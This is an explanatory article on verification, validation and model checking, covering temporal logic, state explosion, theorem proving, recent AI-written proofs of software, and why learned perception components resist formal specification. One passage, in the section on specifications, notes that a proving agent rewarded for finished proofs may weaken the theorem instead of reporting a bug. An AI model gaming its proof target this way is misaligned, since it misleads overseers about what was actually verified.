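# Verifying and validating learning systems, compared with formal methods such as model checking

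## What are verification, validation and model checking?

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that the system does what its users need in the setting where they use it, which includes checking that the requirements are right. Model checking is a verification technique in which an algorithm explores every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach, and reports either that a given property holds or a specific way it can be violated. These methods were developed for circuits, protocols and programs that people designed piece by piece. Many systems now contain parts fitted to data, and the same checks establish much less about those parts.

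### Two checks and one thermostat

Verification addresses the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation addresses "Am I building the right product?", according to UC Irvine lecture slides that take their definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verifying a product means showing by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that it complies with every "shall" statement in its requirements. Validating it means showing that it achieves its intended purpose in the intended environment.

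Verification and validation require different knowledge. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a software provider that seeks verification against a client's specification. This requires only the specification and the product. Validation also requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation that will use the system, and a supplier may have none of it.

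Programmable thermostats show how a product can pass verification and fail validation. A thermostat can meet the requirement to change the target temperature at the times the user has set, but it will only reduce energy use as hoped if people program it to turn the heating down at night and when they are out. According to Berkeley Lab's *Measuring the Usability of Programmable Thermostats*, ENERGY STAR, the US government's energy efficiency labelling scheme, concluded in 2008 that homes with programmable thermostats were saving less than expected and might even be using more energy than homes without them. The suspected cause was that people programmed them wrongly or not at all. ENERGY STAR made manufacturers drop the label from products made on or after 31 December 2009.

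Later research supported the suspicion. Many occupants interviewed for *How People Actually Use Thermostats* used the device as an on-off switch, and 89% of respondents to an online survey rarely or never used its programming function. People can use a thermostat this way even when it has no fault.

The obvious fix was to require that thermostats be easier to use, and ENERGY STAR planned a specification along those lines, but new requirements also need validation. *Field Evaluation of Programmable Thermostats* reports a trial in 77 apartments, a random half of which got a high-usability thermostat and the rest a basic one. Temperatures and furnace activity recorded through the heating season showed no significant difference in energy-saving behaviour between the two groups. The trial covered only one housing complex, so the result may not hold for every home, but it shows why NASA's software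 handbook tells project managers to validate requirements as well as finished products.

The word "validation" has a second meaning in machine learning. Engineers often use it for tuning, the stage at which they compare a few trained models on data set aside for the purpose. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, notes this usage in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* but avoids it. A "validation accuracy" of 95% is therefore a tuning result, and it is weak evidence that a product meets anyone's needs. AI terminology is still changing. In August 2026 NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* and asked for comments on its definitions of verification and validation. However, the systems engineer Laura Pullum argues in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* that the high-level definitions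 stay the same when a system contains AI, although the difficulty of satisfying them changes.

### The formal question

Requirements in ordinary English leave room for argument. Formal verification removes that room by proving that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual procedure, which takes three inputs:

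- **S**, a model of the system.
- **E**, the environment model: a description of the system's surroundings that the proof assumes.
- **Φ** (the Greek letter phi), the property to check. This is the specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do.

The question is whether S, running in E, always satisfies Φ, written S ∥ E ⊨ Φ, where ∥ means "running together with" and ⊨ means "satisfies". The claim covers every run the two models allow, however unlikely.

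In a simplified thermostat example, the controller S reads the room temperature in whole degrees once a minute. It switches the heater on at 18° or below, switches it off at 21° or above, and otherwise leaves it as it was. The environment E is a room that warms by one or two degrees a minute with the heater on and cools by zero, one or two degrees a minute with it off. The room starts at 20° with the heater off. The property Φ is that the temperature never leaves the range from 17° to 22°.

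The answer is YES. The room can cool to 17° only from 19°, and at 17° the heater comes on. It can warm to 22° only from 20°, and at 22° the heater goes off. If E also includes an open window, so that the room may lose a degree a minute even with the heater on, the answer for the same controller becomes NO, with the counterexample 20°, 19°, 17°, 16°.

A YES is a strong result because it covers runs that no tester would think to try, and some tools also supply a proof. But it applies only to the models. If the real room has a window that E leaves out, the room can get cold even though the proof is valid. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on formal verification, lists incorrect environment models as a cause of missed bugs. It gives timing as an example of something difficult to model, because a program's running time depends heavily on the processor and the memory layout.

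*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the general form of such a theorem: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. A verified system can therefore still disappoint because the assumptions are false, as with the window, or because the requirements are wrong. The paper's example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can maximise its total by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. The thermostat property above has a similar gap. It leaves out energy use, so a thermostat could satisfy it without saving any energy.

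Formal methods alone cannot show that a specification describes desirable behavior because, as Russell and colleagues point out, "desirable" has no separate formal definition to check the specification against. Even when a proof completes the verification of a system, validation still needs people who know what the system is for.

A NO is often more useful to an engineer than a YES, because the counterexample is a concrete run to replay and debug. But the counterexample can be a false alarm. Engineers often deliberately make E broad enough to include behaviour that could never happen. A YES then still holds for the real environment, because the proof covers it, but the tool may report a failure that only an impossible environment could cause. Someone therefore has to check whether the counterexample could really happen.

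S, E and Φ are much easier to write down for some systems than for others. The table adapts two examples from Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) and takes the car's property from Seshia and colleagues.

| System | S | E | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device driver | The driver's code | A model of the operating system that calls it | For example, the driver never stops in a deadlock, a state in which each process waits for another |
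| Thermostat | The switching rule | How fast the room can warm and cool | The temperature stays in range |
| Self-driving car | The car, including a trained vision component | Traffic, roads, pedestrians, buildings | The car keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving |

A device driver interacts with the operating system through a well-defined interface, so engineers can write its environment model, E, in full. The car's environment includes traffic and pedestrians, which engineers would still have to model.

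### Systems that learn

A learning system gets some of its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Its core is a function with many numerical parameters, possibly millions. In a loan-scoring model, the input x is an applicant's income, debts and payment history. The output f(x; θ) is an estimated probability that the applicant will repay, where θ stands for all the parameters.

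Training starts with n past loans whose outcomes y are known, and adjusts θ to make the average error on them small:

minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far each estimate was from what happened. Programmers choose the form of f and the training procedure, but nobody writes the rule that turns down a particular applicant. The trained part is often one component among many. For example, a car may contain a neural network that recognises pedestrians and ordinary code that applies the brakes.

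Verification depends heavily on whether θ changes after release. If the system is frozen after training, θ stays fixed and there is only one S to examine. The FDA calls such a model "locked", and its definition adds that the same input always produces the same output. Fixed parameters do not guarantee this. For example, a chatbot with frozen parameters may still choose its words partly at random and give different answers to the same question.

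Many developers retrain their systems periodically. A lender might refit its model every quarter on recent loans and release the result as a new version. The model does not change between releases, but over a few years the lender uses a series of functions, S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, and a proof about S₁ does not automatically apply to S₂.

Some systems learn while in use, updating θ as new data arrives. For example, a robot might adjust its grip each time it drops an object. The same input can then produce different outputs at different times, by design. To verify such a system before release, an engineer would have to model the updating procedure as part of S and the data the system will receive as part of E. According to Seshia and colleagues, engineers must either account for future changes in the learner when they verify the system or repeat the verification as the system changes. Adaptive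 systems, whose behaviour changes after release, include both systems that learn in use and systems that developers retrain or update.

### Operating conditions and distribution shift

A system's operating conditions are the stated range of situations in which its makers intend it to work. Engineers of self-driving vehicles call this range the "operational design domain". For a driverless shuttle, the conditions might be marked roads in one town, in daylight, without snow, at under 40 kilometres an hour. For a loan model, they might be personal loans up to a fixed sum, to adults in one country.

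For a trained model, how often each situation occurs matters as well as the range of situations. Suppose a loan model misjudges 2% of salaried applicants and 12% of self-employed ones. If the test data contain nine salaried applicants for every self-employed one, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. If the lender then opens a branch where four applicants in ten are self-employed, the rate there doubles to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%, even though the model is the same and every applicant falls within the operating conditions.

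This is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. The FDA glossary describes much the same thing as "data drift", and its medical examples include differences between clinics, changes in the patient population, and new ways of collecting data. The relation between inputs and outcomes can change too. In a recession, an applicant may be less likely to repay than someone with the same income and debts was a year earlier. Shift can also occur when nothing in the world has changed. A lender usually knows the outcomes only of loans it granted, so the training data leave out the people it turned down, who may well apply again.

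Where traditional verification has an environment model, Wing proposes adding an explicit description D of the data, including data nobody has seen yet, and asking whether the trained model satisfies the property given D. Requiring the property to hold for every possible D would make little sense, because a trained model is only meant for the kinds of data found in the setting where it is used. Somebody therefore has to specify those kinds of data and have grounds for trusting that specification. Wing acknowledges that this could be circular, because the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones that went into building the model.

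### When the right behaviour depends on context

For some software, people can write down the inputs, the rules and the setting. A sorting program, for example, receives a list and must return the same items in sorted order, and whether it has done so does not depend on who is asking or why.

For other tasks, the correct output depends on the context. Wing gives the example of a model that recognises cars. On the road, it should recognise a car whether or not the door is dented, but on a factory line that checks new cars for damage, it should react to the dent. The same image has a different correct output in each setting, so a specification that covers only the image is incomplete.

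Most learning systems fall on this side, since developers tend to turn to training when they cannot write the rules. But an engineer may be able to completely define the inputs and outputs of a small network that approximates a known table of numbers. The thermostat, which used no learning, also went wrong because of how households behaved.

### Three sources of evidence

Evidence about a system can come from proof, from testing before deployment and from checking in use. Proof covers every case that its mathematical models allow, but it depends on those models being right. NIST's 2025 outline describes formal verification of large models as "not generally achievable" at present. Testing runs the actual system on a finite number of cases, so it does not need a complete mathematical model of the system. Test results can support only a probability about untested cases, and only if the test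 cases resemble those the system will meet later.

Checking in use means observing the system in its real setting, with its real users. It can reveal shifts that nobody foresaw, though sometimes only after the system has done harm. Evidence of this sort, from occupied homes, exposed the trouble with programmable thermostats. Medical device regulators now plan for this checking from the start. The contents of *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from their international forum, IMDRF, place verification and validation before deployment, and list monitoring and real-world performance evaluation as separate steps after it.

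## How does model checking work, and when does it succeed?

A model checker checks whether S ∥ E ⊨ Φ by searching. It starts from the system's initial state, follows every step the models allow, and stops when it finds a violation of the property or runs out of new states. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, invented the method independently in the early 1980s. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for founding the field.

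### Two processes and a printer

A state is a snapshot of everything the model keeps track of at one moment. A transition is a single step from one state to another. Suppose that two running programs, or "processes", share a printer, and that each is always in one of three local states:

- **I**: idle.
- **C**: it has checked that the printer is free but has not started printing.
- **P**: printing.

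A process can move from I to C only while the other process is not printing. It can move from C to P at any time, because it has already done its check, and from P back to I when it finishes. The processes move one at a time and in any order, since a programmer cannot predict how the operating system will alternate between them. Two letters describe the state of the system, the first for process 1 and the second for process 2. The system starts in II and has 3 × 3 = 9 conceivable states.

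The requirement is that the two processes never print at once. A model checker needs this in a formal language, usually a temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators about time. Amir Pnueli, who introduced temporal logic into computer science, received the Turing Award for it in 1996. The main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). With p₁ for "process 1 is printing", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the requirement becomes:

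G ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂)

An engineer might also require that a process which has checked the printer eventually gets to print. With c₁ for "process 1 has checked" and → for "implies", this is:

G (c₁ → F p₁)

The first formula is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A finite run can violate it. The second is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Only an infinite run can violate it, because the process might still print after any finite wait.

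Some requirements that sound simple in English produce long formulas. A standard example is the requirement that, after someone calls a lift to a floor, it may arrive at that floor at most twice before opening its doors there. In temporal logic this takes several nested "until" operators, and an engineer who misplaces one will check a different requirement.

### The search and the counterexample

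For a safety property, the simplest algorithm has four steps:

1. Put the initial state on a list of states to examine.
2. Take the first state off the list. If it violates the property, stop and report the run that led to it.
3. Otherwise, work out every state that one transition can reach from it. Add the ones that have not come up before to the end of the list, and record which state each came from.
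4. If the list is empty, report that the property holds. If it is not, go back to step 2.

The search has to end, because the model has finitely many states and each is added to the list at most once. Here is how the search runs on the printer model.

| Steps from the start | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | II |
| 1 | CI, IC |
| 2 | PI, CC, IP |
| 3 | PC, CP |
| 4 | PP |

In PP both processes are printing. The checker follows its records back to the start and returns the run II, CI, CC, PC, PP. Process 1 checks the printer and finds it free. Process 2 does the same before process 1 starts printing. Then process 1 starts, followed by process 2. Since the algorithm examines states in order of their distance from the start, no shorter run can cause the fault. A tester could run the real program thousands of times and miss it, because process 2 has to check the printer in the brief gap between process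 1's check and the moment process 1 starts printing.

Merging the two steps fixes the fault, because a process then goes straight from I to P if the other is not printing. The search now finds only II, PI and IP. PP is not among them, so the property holds in every reachable state. This result applies to the real program only if the machine carries out the merged step as one indivisible operation. If something can interrupt the operation halfway, the model is wrong and the fault returns.

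Liveness properties need a different search, in which the algorithm looks for a loop that the system can enter and never leave. In the original model, the run II, CI leads into the loop CI, CC, CP and back to CI. Process 2 repeatedly checks, prints and finishes, while process 1 has checked but never gets another turn. An engineer may assume "fairness", meaning that the operating system eventually gives every process a turn. Adding this assumption to the environment model changes the answer for G (c₁ → F p₁) from NO to YES, though the processes are the same.

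### State explosion

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Twenty processes with three local states each have 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion. Under the original rules all of them are reachable, because any group of processes can check while the printer is free, and any of those can then start. At five bytes per state, a list of them would fill about 17 gigabytes, which a good workstation can hold. Forty processes have about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would fill about 120 million terabytes at ten bytes each.

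Data makes this worse, because a single 32-bit integer can multiply the number of states by 4.3 billion. But the number of reachable states may be far smaller than the number of combinations. With the merged step, twenty processes reach only 21 states, one where every process is idle and twenty where exactly one is printing. Engineers often cannot tell in advance whether a system has few reachable states, so researchers developed ways to avoid listing states one by one.

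Symbolic search handles whole sets of states as formulas. The formula "process 1 is not printing, and process 2 is not printing", and so on up to process 20, has twenty clauses and describes 2²⁰ states, just over a million. The algorithm begins with a formula R₀ for the initial state and repeats

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∨ Next(Rₖ)

where ∨ means "or" and Next(R) describes every state one transition away from R. When a round adds nothing, the formula describes exactly the reachable states, and the tool checks whether any of them violates the property. Early tools stored these formulas as binary decision diagrams, a compact kind of graph that Ken McMillan's work made popular. The diagrams are often small, but for some functions, including multiplication, they also grow exponentially.

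Bounded search asks a narrower question: can anything go wrong within k steps? The tool writes the question as one large formula:

Initial(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

It then passes this formula to a satisfiability solver, which looks for values that make the formula true. For the original printer model, there is no solution with k = 3, so an engineer who stopped there would miss the fault. With k = 4 there is a solution, and its values give the run to PP. Bounded search is therefore mainly a way to find bugs. It proves a safety property only if one can also show that every reachable state lies within k steps of the start.

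Abstraction replaces the model with a simpler one that allows everything the original allows, and perhaps more. If the simpler model never reaches a bad state, the original cannot either. However, the extra behavior can cause false alarms, as it does in a deliberately broad environment model. Suppose a tool checks the repaired printer but starts with an abstraction that ignores the condition "only if the other process is not printing". It finds the run II, PI, PP and replays it on the full model, where the second step is impossible. The tool uses the reason for the failure to restore the missing condition, searches again and reports that the property holds. Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. For a large program, the first abstraction may keep only a few true-or-false facts about the data, and the tool adds more when a false alarm shows that it needs them.

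None of these remedies works every time. No algorithm can settle every question of this kind for programs with unlimited memory, so a software model checker will sometimes run out of time or return "unknown".

### Theorem proving

A check of the printer with 2 processes, then 3, then 20 would still leave all the larger numbers open. A mathematical proof can cover them all at once. For the repaired rules it takes three steps:

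1. At the start, no process is printing.
2. Suppose that at most one process is printing now. If the next step is a start, the rules require that nobody is printing, so afterwards exactly one process is. If the next step is a finish, the number goes down by one.
3. Therefore at most one process is ever printing, however many there are.

The statement "at most one process is printing" is an invariant, meaning it is true at the start and every transition preserves it. This invariant is obvious, but in a real system the property is often too weak to prove that every transition preserves it, and somebody has to find a stronger invariant that implies it. Much of the work of theorem proving goes into finding these stronger invariants.

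Engineers write such proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). The assistant's kernel, a small program, checks every step, so a reader does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof. When the property is false, a proof assistant is less helpful than a model checker, which returns a counterexample, because a failed proof attempt may mean only that the author has not found the right argument.

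Machine-checked proof can handle systems far too large for exhaustive search. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts how CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, showed in 2005 that verifying a realistic compiler was feasible. The operating system core seL4, about 8,700 lines of C, has a machine-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires for every input. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) notes that this took years of expert work. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes such proofs as time-consuming and error-prone even for experts. It reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed a human "project manager" to guide the whole project.

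### Where these methods fit

Cache coherence suits model checking well. Each core of a processor keeps its own copies of parts of the main memory, and a protocol has to prevent two cores from changing their copies of the same data at the same time. This is the printer property again, with "may write" in place of "is printing". The designers know every rule of the protocol because they wrote it, and the cores exchange a few fixed kinds of messages. Programs may request data in any order, but the environment model can allow every order.

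Device drivers have much the same advantages, since the verifier has the driver's code and the interface with the operating system is narrow. Many of the important properties are short, for example that the driver never tries to take a lock it already holds. Engineers can over-approximate the operating system instead of modeling it exactly, by assuming it can make any permitted call at any time with any permitted values, though this causes some false alarms. But an over-approximation that includes behavior that would break any driver is too broad to be useful, because every driver then fails the check.

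The annual Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, gives an idea of how far automatic tools have come with ordinary programs. In 2026 it ran 61 verifiers on 36,402 tasks in the programming language C, according to its organisers, Beyer and Strejček, in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*. Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer. There are six properties for C:

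- the program never reaches a given function, which an engineer can use to mark an error;
- it uses memory safely;
- it releases all its memory before it ends;
- its arithmetic on signed whole numbers never overflows;
- it has no data races, in which parts of a program use the same data at once without coordination;
- it eventually stops.

All but the first of these properties apply to most C programs, whatever their purpose. That makes them easy to specify, but a tax calculator could satisfy all of them and still calculate the wrong tax.

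Some of the tasks come from working software, including Linux device drivers and Intel's TDX module, which helps isolate virtual machines on shared servers. The organisers increased the number of TDX tasks from 146 in 2025 to 836 in 2026. To support these tasks, they introduced a function that fills a block of memory with arbitrary contents, so a single line of code can over-approximate the environment by making the verifier consider every possible value.

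The competition's results are weaker evidence of how the tools perform on unfamiliar code, because the tasks are public and teams can run their tools on them and fix problems before the final evaluation. The model S can also be uncertain. Beyer and Strejček describe clear formal semantics, an exact account of what each statement does, as "painfully missing" for C and Java. To guard against mistakes in the tools, the competition has verifiers produce "witnesses", which record evidence for their answers, and it ran separate validators on 229,118 of them.

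Ordinary code changes often, but engineers can rerun automatic proofs after each change, as they did in a contest to verify the standard library of the programming language Rust. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes how faster compilation made it practical to run thousands of proofs in continuous integration, the automatic checks that follow each change. The library is still not fully verified.

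### How AI changed the cost

Until recently, the effort of writing proofs limited theorem proving to a few important programs. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says such work used to require years of expert effort. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

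The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each library has one or more entry points, small test programs that pass an input to the library's code. A fuzz test contains a rough specification that the program should not crash on the given input. The researchers turned this into a statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Claude wrote proofs of this statement for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

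Fuzzing could never cover all the same inputs, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs of that size. While working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, as the Russian technology news site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

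The proofs run to about 180 million lines. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a binary, or compiled program, of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction. By comparison, the 2005 Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem, a result about colouring maps, has about 60,000 lines. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, but 180 million lines is too many to write by hand.

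The guarantee applies only to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor (an open processor design), a model of how Linux behaves and a fixed amount of memory. Each program is single-threaded, meaning it does one thing at a time, and contains all its library code in one file. The proof does not cover faults from threads, from code loaded while the program runs or from faulty hardware. It also does not cover any use of a library that the 239 entry points do not exercise. Some programs needed changes before Claude could prove anything about them, and for others no proof was found. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of these unproved programs, along with proofs for the programs that needed no changes.

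On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a project with a more ambitious specification, for *libsignal*, the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent writes specifications under human guidance and a team of other agents looks for proofs. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

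The agents proved several properties that matter to Signal's users. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. These are the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. They contain about 6.5 million lines of Lean, although the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million". EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of *libsignal*.

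Both projects worked on compiled machine code instead of the source code that programmers write. A compiler bug can make a program misbehave even if its source code has been proved correct, while a proof about machine code covers the instructions that the processor receives. Working on machine code also lets researchers use one model of a processor to verify programs written in many languages. This is harder for x86, the complicated design that most desktop and server programs run on, than for the relatively simple RISC-V. In October 2026 the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a machine-checked proof about an entire x86 Linux program, including the parts of the standard C library inside it. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, writes that the project combined AI models with expert human guidance.

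In all of these projects, AI wrote proofs about ordinary code: software libraries, a messaging protocol and a Linux program. The proofs do not show that Claude or Gemini is safe, because they are not about either model's behaviour. Nor do they depend on the models being reliable, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof. Proving something about a neural network itself is a separate problem with its own methods.

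### The specification becomes the hard part

A proof kernel checks that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but it cannot check that the definitions describe the real program or that the theorem is the one people wanted. When proofs took years, experts thought hard about both questions before they started. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that the bottleneck has moved to the specification and the model of the program, now that an AI model can produce a proof in hours or days.

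A true theorem can be useless. The printer property G ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂), for example, holds for a system in which both processes stay idle forever. In a more realistic case, an AI system translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for any file under one gigabyte. This guarantee is valuable, but a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, so the theorem does not show that compression makes files smaller.

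AI-written specifications can hide a gap of this kind. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI tool had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. They also point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of reporting a bug. One defence is DeepMind's arrangement, in which the proving agents have to meet a specification that is already approved.

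The model of the program can also be wrong. In a benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Etcd uses a published method called Raft to keep the copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems for this benchmark scored near 100% for correct syntax but only around 46% for agreement with the code.

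Proofs about machine code avoid part of this problem because the tool reads the program's instructions directly, so nobody has to describe the program by hand. The description of the processor and the operating system still has to be right. DeepMind's 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust. A reviewer can read those instead of the proof, which is about 250 times longer, but they would still fill more than 500 pages at 50 lines a page.

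Testing can help check a specification. OpenNET reports that, in the same project as the library proofs, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and a proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. The proof shows that the new interpreter follows a written description of Python, and the tests are evidence that the description matches the Python that people actually use.

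In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the software engineer Alperen Keles (2026) thinks people should stop speaking of "formally verified software" and prefers "formally verifying X properties of Y", with a list of the proof's assumptions. Even CompCert and seL4, which experts reviewed at length, turned out to have bugs. Keles also expects formal verification to work better for some layers of software than for others, and compares a program to a car. A database is like the engine, which has a simple interface and a precise job. A user interface is like the seat, which engineers can measure and design according to guidelines, though they have no formula for comfort.

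## Why do learning systems fit the formal scheme badly?

In a car that must brake for pedestrians, a camera might send images to a neural network, the network report any pedestrians and their distance, and ordinary code apply the brakes. To ask whether S ∥ E ⊨ Φ, an engineer needs a model S of the car, a model E of the street and a property Φ. All three are harder to supply than they were for the printer.

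Seshia and colleagues list five challenges for proving properties of learning systems. Three concern the inputs to verification: modelling the environment, writing the specification and modelling a system that learns. The other two are building computational engines that can handle training, testing and verification at the scale of these systems, and designing systems that are correct by construction. These two also depend on the inputs, because an engine needs a problem to solve and a design method needs a specification to meet.

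### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers. A complete specification of the network would have to state which such lists show a pedestrian. In the printer model, a formula could refer directly to "process 1 is printing" because the program itself kept that value, but no number in an image stands for "pedestrian".

Definitions in English don't help much. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts with a dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", then considers using "person" instead to get closer to what the designers want. The dictionary definition excludes someone in a wheelchair, for whom the car must also brake. "Person" includes them, but it also includes the driver of the next car, and it leaves unclear what the network should report for a life-size photograph of a person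 on a bus shelter.

Logical definitions have the same problem. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a formula that defines a pedestrian in terms of legs, torso, arms and head. The formula is precise, but someone must then define "leg" in terms of pixels, which is no easier than defining "pedestrian" that way. This is known as the grounding problem.

Some people conclude from such cases that developers use learning precisely where Φ is missing, which would leave a verifier with nothing to check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional view that developers use machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm. If engineers could write down which pixel arrays show a pedestrian, they could program that rule instead of training a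 network.

In practice, training data partly take the place of a formal specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the data as an implicit specification of perception, and notes that it is unclear how to state that specification in a formal language. A labelled dataset gives the right answer only for the images in it, so if two networks agree on all of those and disagree on a new one, the dataset does not determine which is right. Engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) also had difficulty specifying requirements in advance, and often relied on driving scenarios and operating conditions instead. They found it hard to specify rare cases and to detect when a car had left its operating conditions.

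But the "no specification" argument is too broad. A specification describes an acceptable answer, not how to find one, and people can often check an answer they could not have worked out. Anyone with a floor plan can check that a proposed route does not pass through a wall, even if they couldn't find a good route themselves. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of ACAS Xu, a benchmark in which a neural network acts as an aircraft's collision-avoidance controller. The network takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and the relative speeds, and returns one of five advisories. The engineers who designed the system wrote nine properties for it. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The engineers could write this property because every input already had a meaning.

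There is also a property that applies to images. A network f is robust around an image x̂ if small changes to the image cause only small changes to the output:

for all x, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Here ‖ ‖ measures distance, and ε and δ are small constants. This formula does not need a definition of "pedestrian", but a network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies it. Somebody also has to choose the images x̂. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, object that nobody can predict all future inputs, and they doubt that robustness around chosen points provides much assurance. The "no specification" argument therefore holds for recognising pedestrians, the most important property here, but not for every property of a learned component.

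Even a perfect definition would be of limited use, because any real camera network misses some pedestrians. We therefore know without running a verifier that the answer to "does it always recognise them?" is no. Training minimises an average error, while model checking returns a yes or a no. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend quantitative specifications, which let a tool measure how well a system meets a requirement.

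### Specifying the car instead of the network

The main reply to the "no specification" argument also comes from Seshia and colleagues, who write that "when the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem". They propose specifying the behaviour of the whole car, from end to end, and leaving the network without a specification of its own. With d for the distance from the car to the nearest object, the minimum-distance requirement becomes:

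G (moving → d ≥ d_min)

This formula has no terms for pedestrians, pixels or learning, but engineers can use it to work out what they need from the network. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 13.9 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres to stop. To stop two metres short of someone standing in the road, it has to start reacting when they are about 23 metres away. At this speed, the network can overlook someone 100 metres away without causing harm, as long as it detects them by the time they are 23 metres away.

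*VERIFAI* (2019) describes a toolkit that is built on this idea and checks a property of the whole system. It analyses perception components in a closed loop, where the network's output affects how the car moves and that movement affects what the camera records next.

However, the requirement is about the true distance d, and the brakes respond only to what the network reports. To prove the requirement, an engineer needs an assumption such as this one:

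**A**: whenever a person is within 23 metres ahead of the car, the network reports them in time.

If we assume A, the rest of the proof is mostly braking physics. But A contains the word "person" again, and whether A is true depends on how people in the street appear in images. So we are assuming that the network meets the specification that nobody could write for it.

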